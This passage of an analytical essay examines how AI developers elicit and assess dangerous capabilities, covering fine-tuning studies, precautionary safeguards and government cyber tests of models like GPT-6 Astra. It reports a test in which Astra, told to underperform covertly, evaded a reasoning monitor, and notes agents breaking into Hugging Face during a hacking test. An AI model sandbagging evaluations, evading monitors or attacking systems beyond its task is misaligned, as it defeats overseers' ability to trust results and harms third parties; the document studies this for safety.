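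Sharing information with outside testers also takes almost no time or money. METR, which tested o1 before its release, estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. OpenAI had not told METR which tool formats the model had learned in training. Mowshowitz said such failures should be very easy to fix.

Fine-tuning and trials with human participants are much more expensive. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed that a well-funded attacker might spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing time for fine-tuning. The Frontier Model Forum describes human uplift studies as "extremely resource intensive". The table sorts the main improvements roughly by cost, using published figures where they exist.

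| Improvement | Cost or duration | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Counting refusals as successes | Rescoring existing answers | Moved Astra from 63% to 90% on one biology test |
| Explaining the model's tool format to testers | Sharing a document | Removes failures caused by badly formed commands |
| Ten attempts at each of five long tasks | At most $50,000, at $1,000 an attempt | Raises a 10% chance of success on a task to about 65% |
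| Rerunning automated benchmarks on the final model | Days | Shows whether the model improved after the tested checkpoint |
| A long attack by an unaided agent | 41 hours for Astra's attack on a browser | Shows whether the model can attack a real target |
| Expert-designed tests of a bottleneck | A few days to a couple of weeks | Shows whether a key obstacle for attackers remains |
| Fine-tuning like a well-funded attacker | Up to a seven-figure sum, plus data | Approaches what a thief or the user of an open model could achieve |
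| A human uplift trial | No standard figure | Measures how much the model helps people |

The $1,000 figure comes from Anthropic's 2023 plan for its autonomy tests. A company that trains leading models can easily afford $50,000. The browser attack took longer but needed little expert labour. OpenAI gave Astra the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, and told its experts to supervise without offering ideas. After 29 hours the model had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

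Expert time is hard to buy. In its 2024 reflections, Anthropic wrote that a human trial needs enough participants, careful statistics and a good measure of what experts can do without the model, and that realistic computer environments take a lot of engineering and must be secure. Because human trials are demanding, the Frontier Model Forum suggests running them periodically and applying the results to similar models, instead of repeating them for every release.

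Developers pay some of the cost of experts only once. For a test of laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI had biologists write up protocols they had used and recruited 12 others with PhDs to set a human baseline. It used the test for an open-weight model in August 2025 and again for Astra a year later. The saving is temporary, though, as OpenAI now thinks models may be close to the test's ceiling and is considering retiring it.

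Cost is therefore a poor reason to leave out extra attempts, ordinary tools, a better answer format or a correction for refusals. Project Naptime showed that such cheap improvements can matter most. Cost is a better reason not to run a human trial before every release.

### Testing in proportion to the danger

A second argument is that full testing is wasteful for a model that is far from dangerous. Anthropic wrote in its October 2024 policy that its approach to risk should be "proportional", with the strictest protections for the most dangerous models. Under that policy, a model that was not "notably more capable" than the last fully assessed one needed no further testing.

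The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar progression for the industry, in which developers first compare a model with older ones, then assess bottlenecks, and, if no bottleneck remains, simulate a large part of the threat.

The reasoning behind this can be written as a simple inequality. Let *q* be the chance that the current verdict is wrong, *d* the chance that a better test would reveal the error, *H* the expected harm from acting on a wrong verdict, and *C* the cost of the better test. The test is worth running if

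*q* × *d* × *H* > *C*

Suppose the test costs $5 million and has a 50% chance of revealing a wrong verdict if there is one, and that acting on a wrong verdict would cause an expected $1 billion of harm. The test is then worth running if the chance of a wrong verdict is above 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show that either side could be right, depending on the model. For a small model that does worse at everything than models already in wide use, the chance may be far below 1%. For o3, Greenblatt's estimate of 35% would make the expected benefit 35 times the cost.

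The inequality also shows why a company may test too little even if it reasons carefully. The developer pays for the test and for any delay, while most of the harm from a biological or cyber attack would fall on other people, so a test that would greatly benefit the public can still be a bad investment for the company.

Developers usually use the cheap tests to estimate the chance of error. If those tests badly understate the model's abilities, the model looks far from dangerous and the developer sees no need for better tests. A developer relying on GPT-4 Turbo's published score of 0.05 on Meta's challenges would have thought a thorough test unnecessary. Proportionality can therefore justify skipping an expensive test only if the initial screening already includes the cheap improvements.

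The Frontier Model Forum argues that when a model is far from a capability threshold, even a significant measurement error would not change the conclusion, but that small gains on a benchmark can matter a great deal when the model is close. It adds that developers may choose to test too many models rather than too few, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

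A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had helped with the 2024 policy, was unusually frank in making the proportional argument. Anthropic had written that it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. On LessWrong, the employee gave a more precise version, saying that there had been significant under-elicitation but that the models were far enough below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. This concedes the critics' point about the measurement but defends the conclusion that the models were below the thresholds. It is a good defence if somebody has estimated how much better elicitation would raise the scores. For improvements that take little time or money, the easiest way to find out is to make them and rerun the tests.

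### The line between eliciting an ability and training it in

In its 2024 reflections, Anthropic also made an argument that would hold even with unlimited money. Prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts, can all make a model better at a task. Anthropic concluded that it could not guarantee that its tests had drawn out every relevant ability, or clearly distinguish drawing out an ability the model already had from training in a new one.

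A model may fail to find errors in laboratory protocols until testers train it on examples. If a hundred examples are enough, it had probably learned the biology already and only needed to learn what kind of answer the testers wanted. If it needs a hundred thousand, it may learn much of the biology from them. No particular number of examples separates the two cases, so "everything the model can do" has no exact meaning, and a critic can always ask for one more round of training.

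OpenAI includes a similar limit as a standing warning. The o1 system card says that its results should be seen as a lower bound, because more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs, new kinds of interaction or different scaffolding could reveal further abilities. The Astra card, published almost two years later, gives nearly the same list.

The warning is accurate, but it applies equally to careful and careless tests, and it does not indicate how far above the lower bound the model might be. It matters little for Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity, which rests on demonstrated ability. It matters much more for OpenAI's conclusions in the same card that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement.

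The lack of a clear line between elicitation and training becomes manageable once a developer specifies the attacker. Someone who wants to misuse a model cares whether they can afford to get an ability from it, not whether the ability was hidden in the model or came from extra training. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly advises developers to match their elicitation to what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve. Anthropic's 2023 limit of 1% of the original training cost worked in a similar way. Such rules give testers a point at which to stop, without settling where elicitation ends and training begins.

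Developers can't use an attacker's budget to decide when to stop testing a model that hides its abilities for reasons of its own. To test whether Astra could do this, OpenAI told it to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of those made by its predecessor. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". It had not seen the model do so unprompted in these tests, but a larger budget for attempts would not solve the problem if it arose.

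### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study

Four months after the Financial Times report, OpenAI went much further in testing a model before release. It was about to release gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone could download and retrain. Tests of the released version would have been a poor guide to what an attacker could do with it, so Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

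They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialised data and the seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then trained the model in several ways:

- To remove refusals, they rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities.
- For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it expert data. Early experiments had shown that it was furthest from human experts at debugging laboratory protocols, so they had o3 insert errors into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.
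- For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges with a command line and a browser, after blocking websites that contained the solutions.

The biology training made a large difference. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The retrained model still did worse than experts at debugging protocols. It was one point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, its average was similar to o3's.

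The cybersecurity training achieved very little. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The retrained model may have improved slightly on professional-level hacking challenges, but the change was within the margin of error. Training on another model's successful solutions, or having gpt-oss choose between several next steps, added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach a 75% success rate. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably expose an attacker on a live system. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, which more hacking practice did not correct.

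OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group had concluded from the results that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, even after this training. A test of the released model could not have supported that conclusion nearly as well. But the conclusion relies on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. If OpenAI had underrated o3, it could have underrated gpt-oss for the same reason. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledged that their data were limited, that their scaffolding was simple, and that further pretraining on biology might have improved the model more.

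An outside review offers rare evidence that a developer can significantly improve elicitation under a deadline. METR (2025) examined OpenAI's method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had asked for proposals it could carry out within 14 business days. By METR's count, OpenAI fully implemented eight, including all four urgent ones on elicitation, but only two of the six suggestions for additional tests. For example, it trained the model on data closer to an important protocol-debugging test and reran every model on a corrected version of that test.

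METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for deciding that a model is High. This was the one urgent request that OpenAI met only in part, though it should have been among the least expensive to meet. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds for biology, registered in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them, and neither money nor computing time explains that omission.

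The study does not mean that every developer should fine-tune every model this way. OpenAI could not recall the weights of gpt-oss or block its users, so a mistake would have been permanent. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers has less need for the specialised training. But Wallace and colleagues found that most of the improvement in biology came from removing the model's refusals and letting it use the browser. A developer can test the effect of both on any model without reproducing the rest of a million-dollar attack.

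### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

Developers that sell in the European Union have less freedom to decide how much testing is enough. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies can meet the safety requirements of the EU's AI Act for the models that pose the greatest risks. The Code is optional because companies can show compliance in other ways, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). The Act's requirements are binding, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

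The Code allows testing to be proportionate by distinguishing two levels of it. While developing and selling a model, a company runs "lighter-touch" tests, such as automated benchmarks, at points it defines in advance by time, training computation or similar measures. Worrying results should lead to broader or deeper testing. The company must also complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market, though it doesn't have to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate.

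The tests in a full assessment must meet a higher standard. The Code calls for state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of understating the model's capabilities and at least matches what the relevant attackers could do. Testers must have adequate time and computing power. When the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, among other uncertainties. The Code requires this margin in addition to good elicitation, though developers have sometimes offered a margin as a substitute.

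Samwald and colleagues make only limited allowance for cost. They write that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, and that smaller companies should have simpler ways to comply. They also write that companies will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. A large developer may therefore use a cheap test if it rules out the risk, but may not use an inconclusive one because a better test is expensive. To reduce the expense, the Code encourages companies to share testing methods and infrastructure.

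Companies must normally have independent outside evaluators test their models, but the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. A company is exempt if it cannot find a qualified evaluator, or if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already met the Code's requirements, based partly on comparable benchmark scores. The second exemption saves money where a new model adds little risk, but any error in the older model's tests then carries over to the new model.

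## The reply that precautionary safeguards make the exact verdict less important

A developer that has no conclusive test, or cannot finish one before release, can give a model the safeguards it would give a dangerous one. Developers have done this several times since 2025, first to guard against biological weapons and later against cyberattacks. Developers who give this reply concede that the test may have understated the model's abilities, but argue that the mistake does less harm because the safeguards are already in place.

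### When a wrong verdict changes the decision

Let *p* be the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, and *L* the expected loss if it does and the developer adds no safeguards. Safeguards that cost *c* and prevent a fraction *r* of that loss are worth applying if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / (*rL*)

The right-hand side of the second form is the break-even probability. Suppose weak elicitation leads a developer to put *p* at 5%, when a better test would have led it to 35%, Greenblatt's figure for o3 and biological weapons. The error changes the decision only if the break-even probability lies between 5% and 35%. In the table, the safeguards cost $100 million and prevent half the loss. All the numbers are illustrative.

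| Expected loss (*L*) | Break-even probability | Decision at 5% | Decision at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | 50% | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| $2 billion | 10% | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| $10 billion | 2% | Safeguards | Safeguards |

The reply is strongest when the expected loss is very large and the safeguards are fairly cheap. The developer should then apply them whether the probability that the model has the dangerous capability is 5% or 35%, and a better test would not change that choice. This also strengthens the argument from cost, because there is no reason to pay for a test to inform a decision it cannot change.

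Biological weapons do not necessarily fall in this category, even though a pandemic could cost trillions of dollars, because *L* also depends on how likely somebody is to use the model to cause one. If a pandemic would cost $1 trillion and a dangerous model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to one, *L* would be $1 billion. The break-even point would then be 20%, and the error would matter.

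Precaution can still be the right choice in that middle range if the developer doubts its own test. In the $2 billion case, suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that the test was sound and *p* is 5%, or that the test missed a lot and *p* is 35%. Its overall estimate should be 20%, which is above the break-even point of 10%. Wrongly leaving safeguards out would also be a bigger mistake than wrongly adding them. If *p* is really 5%, adding safeguards would cost $100 million and prevent an expected $50 million of harm, a net loss of $50 million. If *p* is really 35%, leaving them out would save $100 million but allow an extra $350 million of expected harm, a net loss of $250 million.

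Developers do not publish calculations like these. They use a simpler rule: they apply safeguards when they cannot rule out the danger. This is a rough way of acting on a low break-even point, and it means a test no longer has to establish that a model is dangerous. But the developer still has to decide which models are clearly harmless, and a model can look harmless because its capabilities were under-elicited.

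### The precautionary decisions of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which are meant for models that could help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says, "we have not determined whether the ASL-3 Standard is required for this model". The company had determined that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 safeguards, but it was still studying whether the model needed ASL-3 and said it might go back to the weaker ASL-2 safeguards.

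Anthropic decided on the precaution before it had results for Opus 4. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it expected future models to be near or over the threshold soon, and it chose to protect its next most advanced model whether or not tests showed a need. It wanted the safeguards ready before they became necessary and expected to learn from running them. Its concern grew when Opus 4 clearly beat its predecessor on some weapons-related tests and some outside experts said the model behaved differently in kind from any they had tried.

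The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that monitor conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of harmful answers. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also added security measures to stop criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the model's weights. The classifiers required extra computation, which Anthropic called moderate, and they sometimes blocked legitimate work, so the company exempted organisations it had vetted. For a company of Anthropic's size, these burdens are small compared with stopping a release.

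The same announcement covered a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without the precaution of ASL-3 safeguards because it had made more modest progress and, in Anthropic's judgment, did not approach the threshold. Sonnet 4 was one of the three models that Greenblatt thought might plausibly have crossed a biological threshold. Its safeguards depended on the kind of verdict that critics distrust, whereas underestimating Opus 4 would have made little difference to that model's safeguards.

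OpenAI made a similar decision in July for ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the model as High in biology and chemistry and turned on the safeguards for that level. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says "we do not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, OpenAI's definition of High. OpenAI again called its test results a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

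A model with web access may find the answer to a test question online without being able to work it out, so its score can overstate its ability. OpenAI therefore had reasons to think its scores might be too high as well as too low. Because OpenAI treated the model as High, it did not have to settle which error was larger.

But ChatGPT agent belonged to the same family as o3, which OpenAI had released that spring and classified as below the High threshold. If o3 had already crossed that threshold, as Greenblatt thought possible, the precaution came about three months late.

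By the end of August, Google DeepMind and xAI had also added protections against biological misuse to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4.

### Whether the evidence justified the caution

A few weeks after the release of Opus 4, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI examined Anthropic's decision in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025). They reviewed the published biological tests of eight developers and concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was "largely justified", because the tests made the danger plausible.

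These conclusions are consistent because a low score is more informative than a high one. Ho and Berg argue that a model that does badly on questions about laboratory work probably adds little risk, while a model that does well may or may not be useful to someone in a laboratory. By mid-2025 models were beating human experts on most of the public tests. A "cannot rule out" verdict accurately describes that situation, because the tests could no longer provide reassurance but could not show that the danger was real either.

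The argument that a low score is reassuring assumes adequate elicitation. Ho and Berg could seldom check this, and complained that developers often did not say what elicitation they had used or whether it was sufficient. To their knowledge, four of the eight companies, including xAI, had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk.

Ho and Berg thought two objections from sceptics had some force. One is that laboratory work depends on physical skills that people learn by doing, which written questions cannot measure. The other is that making a biological weapon requires equipment and facilities that are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Neither objection seemed to them strong enough to rule out the danger, and they expected that only physical trials could reduce the uncertainty much.

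Anthropic's own evidence had the same gap. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had Claude with its safeguards removed, especially Opus 4, wrote much better plans, with fewer critical failures, than those who had only the internet. But these trials tested only written planning. In a small 2024 laboratory pilot with eight participants and basic procedures, Anthropic found no sign that an earlier Claude helped. Both groups did surprisingly well, which suggested that a lack of hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than sceptics thought.

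Anthropic described the subject as low-probability and high-impact, and said its staff disagreed about the size of the risk. It was therefore helping to fund a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, together with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio.

### The grey zone and the laboratory trial

In February 2026, Karnofsky gave the Opus 4 decision as his example of the grey zone, in which a developer can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that after more than nine months of work on the risk, including a large controlled trial, "we still lack compelling evidence that it is high either". He did not name the trial, but it was probably one by the research organisation Active Site, whose funders included the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio.

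In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models, which included Opus 4, Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. In up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They made a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

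The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a meaningful difference. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but this fell just short of statistical significance. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the procedures before they got stuck.

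So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time. They later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success somewhat less likely, to 2.62.

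Whether the safeguards were worthwhile can depend on where in that range the true value falls, as another invented example shows. Suppose that without AI there were a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a novice causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and that AI multiplied that chance by the same factor as it multiplied success on a laboratory task. A factor of 1.42 would add $42 million a year in expected losses, and a factor of 2.62 would add $162 million. Safeguards that cost $50 million a year and prevented 80% of the added loss would save about $34 million in the first case, which is less than they cost, and about $130 million in the second. Real attackers also face obstacles that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

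The trial also had an elicitation problem. Participants received four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A more skilled or patient user might have got more help from the same models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. But most novices are unskilled users, so a test based on perfect prompting would overstate the help they get.

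Novices gained much more on tasks they could do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The difference between the two studies supports Ho and Berg's suspicion that written tests overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory.

The trial changed expert opinion somewhat. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. In a personal account published by METR (2026), a researcher who helped run the study writes that several people lowered their risk estimates after seeing the results. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk also moved closer together once respondents had seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts. The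 same forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold effect, which suggests they saw laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles.

All this supports acting before the evidence is complete. A developer that had waited for proof would have left Opus 4 without the stronger safeguards for at least nine months and would still have had no clear answer. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run. Developers released four leading models while participants were in the laboratory. METR's author considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and proposes trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that developers run on each model.

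Under that schedule, developers would release some models before anyone knows the relevant trial result. The author thinks this may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten the safeguards later, but not if the release is irreversible. He also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, because good classifiers take months to develop and they improve with use.

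Adopting safeguards while the risk is still uncertain also takes a lot of work. According to Karnofsky, making Anthropic's models harder to misuse meant building classifiers into its products, keeping the classifiers cheap, handling complaints about blocked requests, deciding on exemptions and making sure that partner companies used the same protections. He believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without its policy, but he is "pretty uncertain" whether the result was worth the effort. If AI has only a small effect on what novices can do, some of that work might have reduced risk more elsewhere, for example in ordinary computer security.

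A precaution can also last a long time without a final verdict. In September 2026, more than a year after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was still treating its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, as High in biology on a precautionary basis. Astra exceeded OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four tests, but OpenAI thought two of those three might have become too easy to be informative. It added that laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

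The exact scores mattered little here. On virology questions, Astra scored 56%, or 63% if OpenAI counted refusals as successes, against a threshold of 31%. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, it scored 48%, or 63% with refusals counted as successes, against a threshold of about 36%. Both results were above the threshold under either scoring method, so OpenAI could not have ruled out the danger even if there had been a fairly large elicitation error on these tests.

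### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

Cybersecurity has provided the most complete test of this reply so far. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, one day after reaching that conclusion and only days after seeing the results that prompted it. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

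OpenAI added safeguards without waiting to find out whether Astra met either condition. It paused internal work that lacked the new controls, moved tests into isolated environments, encrypted the model's weights and monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. The monitors read the model's reasoning and alerted staff, who could interrupt risky activity.

OpenAI was already being more careful because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while taking a hacking test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks afterwards and did not restart one large training run until August 28.

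The Hugging Face incident is a problem for the reply because it suggests that safeguards tied to the wrong capability level can leave out the stage at which harm occurs. The break-in happened during internal testing. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI had not yet given any model that rating. For the models it had rated High, it was concentrating on safeguards for release.

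The precautionary approach worked better for Astra itself. OpenAI announced on September 1 that the model met the Critical threshold, 25 days after saying it could not rule this out. It had based its preparations on the earlier statement, so the final verdict changed little about how it protected the model. In the meantime, OpenAI's evidence had become much stronger. For example, during a test built from recently disclosed browser flaws, Astra found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack.

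Irregular, an outside firm, also found that Astra could attack real software. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a flaw in server software that would let an attacker run commands on the machine, and another in the part of a common browser that runs web pages' code. Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections, so the second attack would have needed a further step to take over an ordinary browser.

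OpenAI could settle the question in weeks because a successful attack proves the ability to attack. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment with a biological weapon, and as the Active Site trial showed, even a harmless substitute takes months and may be inconclusive. Precautions may therefore be temporary in cybersecurity but not in biology. OpenAI's precautions still delayed parts of Astra's development and release and required a significant amount of computation for monitoring. The company also warned users that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems.

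### The UK institute's test

Three months after Astra's release, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that Astra and its successor had broken into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. No model had completed even AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

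AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the new network, Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre, a British government agency, reviewed the design. Earlier AISI networks contained a weak path for models to find. AISI put no such path into Zero Energy and followed many of the practices security experts recommend, so a model had to discover a route the designers had not intended.

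| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Constantin, AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier networks. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

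Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about the Zero Energy network. If the runs were independent, a model that succeeded less than 78% of the time would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). More runs on the same network would add little, but tests on other hardened networks would be more informative, since all twelve runs used the same design and might have exploited the same weaknesses.

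GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to break into the network is consistent with OpenAI's earlier judgment that the model was High and not Critical. The failure cannot prove that judgment right, but it shows that the network was hard enough to stop at least one recent model.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the test network, while a real company might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack. A setup error also gave the model a head start. The results may therefore overstate how often Astra would succeed against a well-defended company.

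AISI also switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, according to the summary of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That was the right way to measure what the models can do. In the break-even calculation, the test is evidence that *p*, the probability of a dangerous ability, is high, but it gives no information about *r*, the share of the harm that OpenAI's safeguards would prevent.

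## Decisions that still depend on an accurate verdict

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, so it did not have to decide whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. At least six other decisions still require developers to know what a model can do.

| Decision | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|
| Stopping at the current level of safeguards | Whether the model is below the next threshold |
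| Releasing a related model without the safeguards | Whether that model is below the current threshold |
| Limiting the safeguards to certain dangers | Whether the model adds much to the others |
| Removing the safeguards later | Whether the model was below the threshold after all |
| Publishing the weights, or choosing how well to guard them | What someone could do with a retrained copy |
| Using and testing the model inside the company | What the model could do without its release safeguards |

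Weak elicitation distorts all six in the same direction, because an under-elicited model seems to need less protection than it does.

### Higher thresholds and related models

Anthropic's policy required it to rule out the need for ASL-4 safeguards for any model it released under ASL-3. Anthropic did so for Opus 4 in the same document where it explained that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold. Applying ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution therefore protects against an elicitation error only if the error is smaller than the model's distance from the next threshold. That distance was probably large in 2025, since a model that helps a novice is still far from one that helps a state weapons programme, but it shrinks as models improve.

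Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 without ASL-3 safeguards, so it needed an accurate verdict on whether the model was below the threshold that requires them. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did better on tasks about acquiring viruses, used tools more effectively and worried expert testers more. But Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 was above the threshold, so showing that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4 could not show that it was below the threshold. Anthropic relied instead on its judgment that Sonnet 4's scores were not close to the threshold. Greenblatt doubted this in a May 2025 post in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, asking how sure Anthropic could be once it allowed for the improvements a realistic attacker could make.

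Underestimating Sonnet 4 would also have made the safeguards on Opus 4 less useful. An attacker blocked by Opus 4 can try Sonnet 4, so filters on Opus 4 prevent only the harm an attacker could not do with the best unfiltered alternative.

A developer can also apply an old verdict to a model that has changed. Gallagher gives an example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In February 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new tests after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing tests applied, and later added that Google had run further safety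 tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

### Dangers outside the filters

Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the company's first filters blocked help only with biological weapons. It said it was considering extending them to some of the others. In the meantime, it relied mainly on the protections it already gave weaker models, such as training them to refuse harmful requests.

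Starting with biology was reasonable if that was where the model could do the most harm. But deciding where it could do the most harm also requires judging its capabilities, and Anthropic withheld the details of its threat models to avoid encouraging attempts.

Anthropic also designed the filters for a particular kind of attacker, a non-expert who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic acknowledged in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it had less protection against threats that require only a little guidance, and against routes to a weapon that it had not focused on. It considered both less likely. But if a model can give a novice most of the necessary help in an afternoon, the filters face a much harder task than Anthropic designed them for.

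### Removing provisional safeguards

Anthropic said it might turn off the ASL-3 measures if it determined that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. To do that, it would need a confident finding that the model was not dangerous, which it had avoided having to make by acting early. It would also have a reason to want that finding, because the filters use computing power and sometimes block legitimate work.

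A competitor's behavior can also lead a developer to lower its safeguards. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (August 2025) quotes clauses from Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies that allow this when another company goes ahead with a dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI would first have to "rigorously confirm" that the other company had done so and announce the change, and it would have to remain more protective than that company.

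Overestimating a model is the dangerous mistake here. If OpenAI wrongly concluded that a competitor's model had reached High, it might weaken its own safeguards in response.

### How strong the safeguards must be

Precaution makes an error in the verdict less important only if the safeguards work. With *p* again the chance of a dangerous ability, *L* the loss without safeguards and *r* the share they prevent, the expected loss that remains is

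remaining loss = *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*

The table uses an invented *L* of $10 billion.

| Share of loss prevented (*r*) | Remaining loss if *p* is 5% | Remaining loss if *p* is 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $250 million | $1.75 billion |
| 90% | $50 million | $350 million |
| 99% | $5 million | $35 million |

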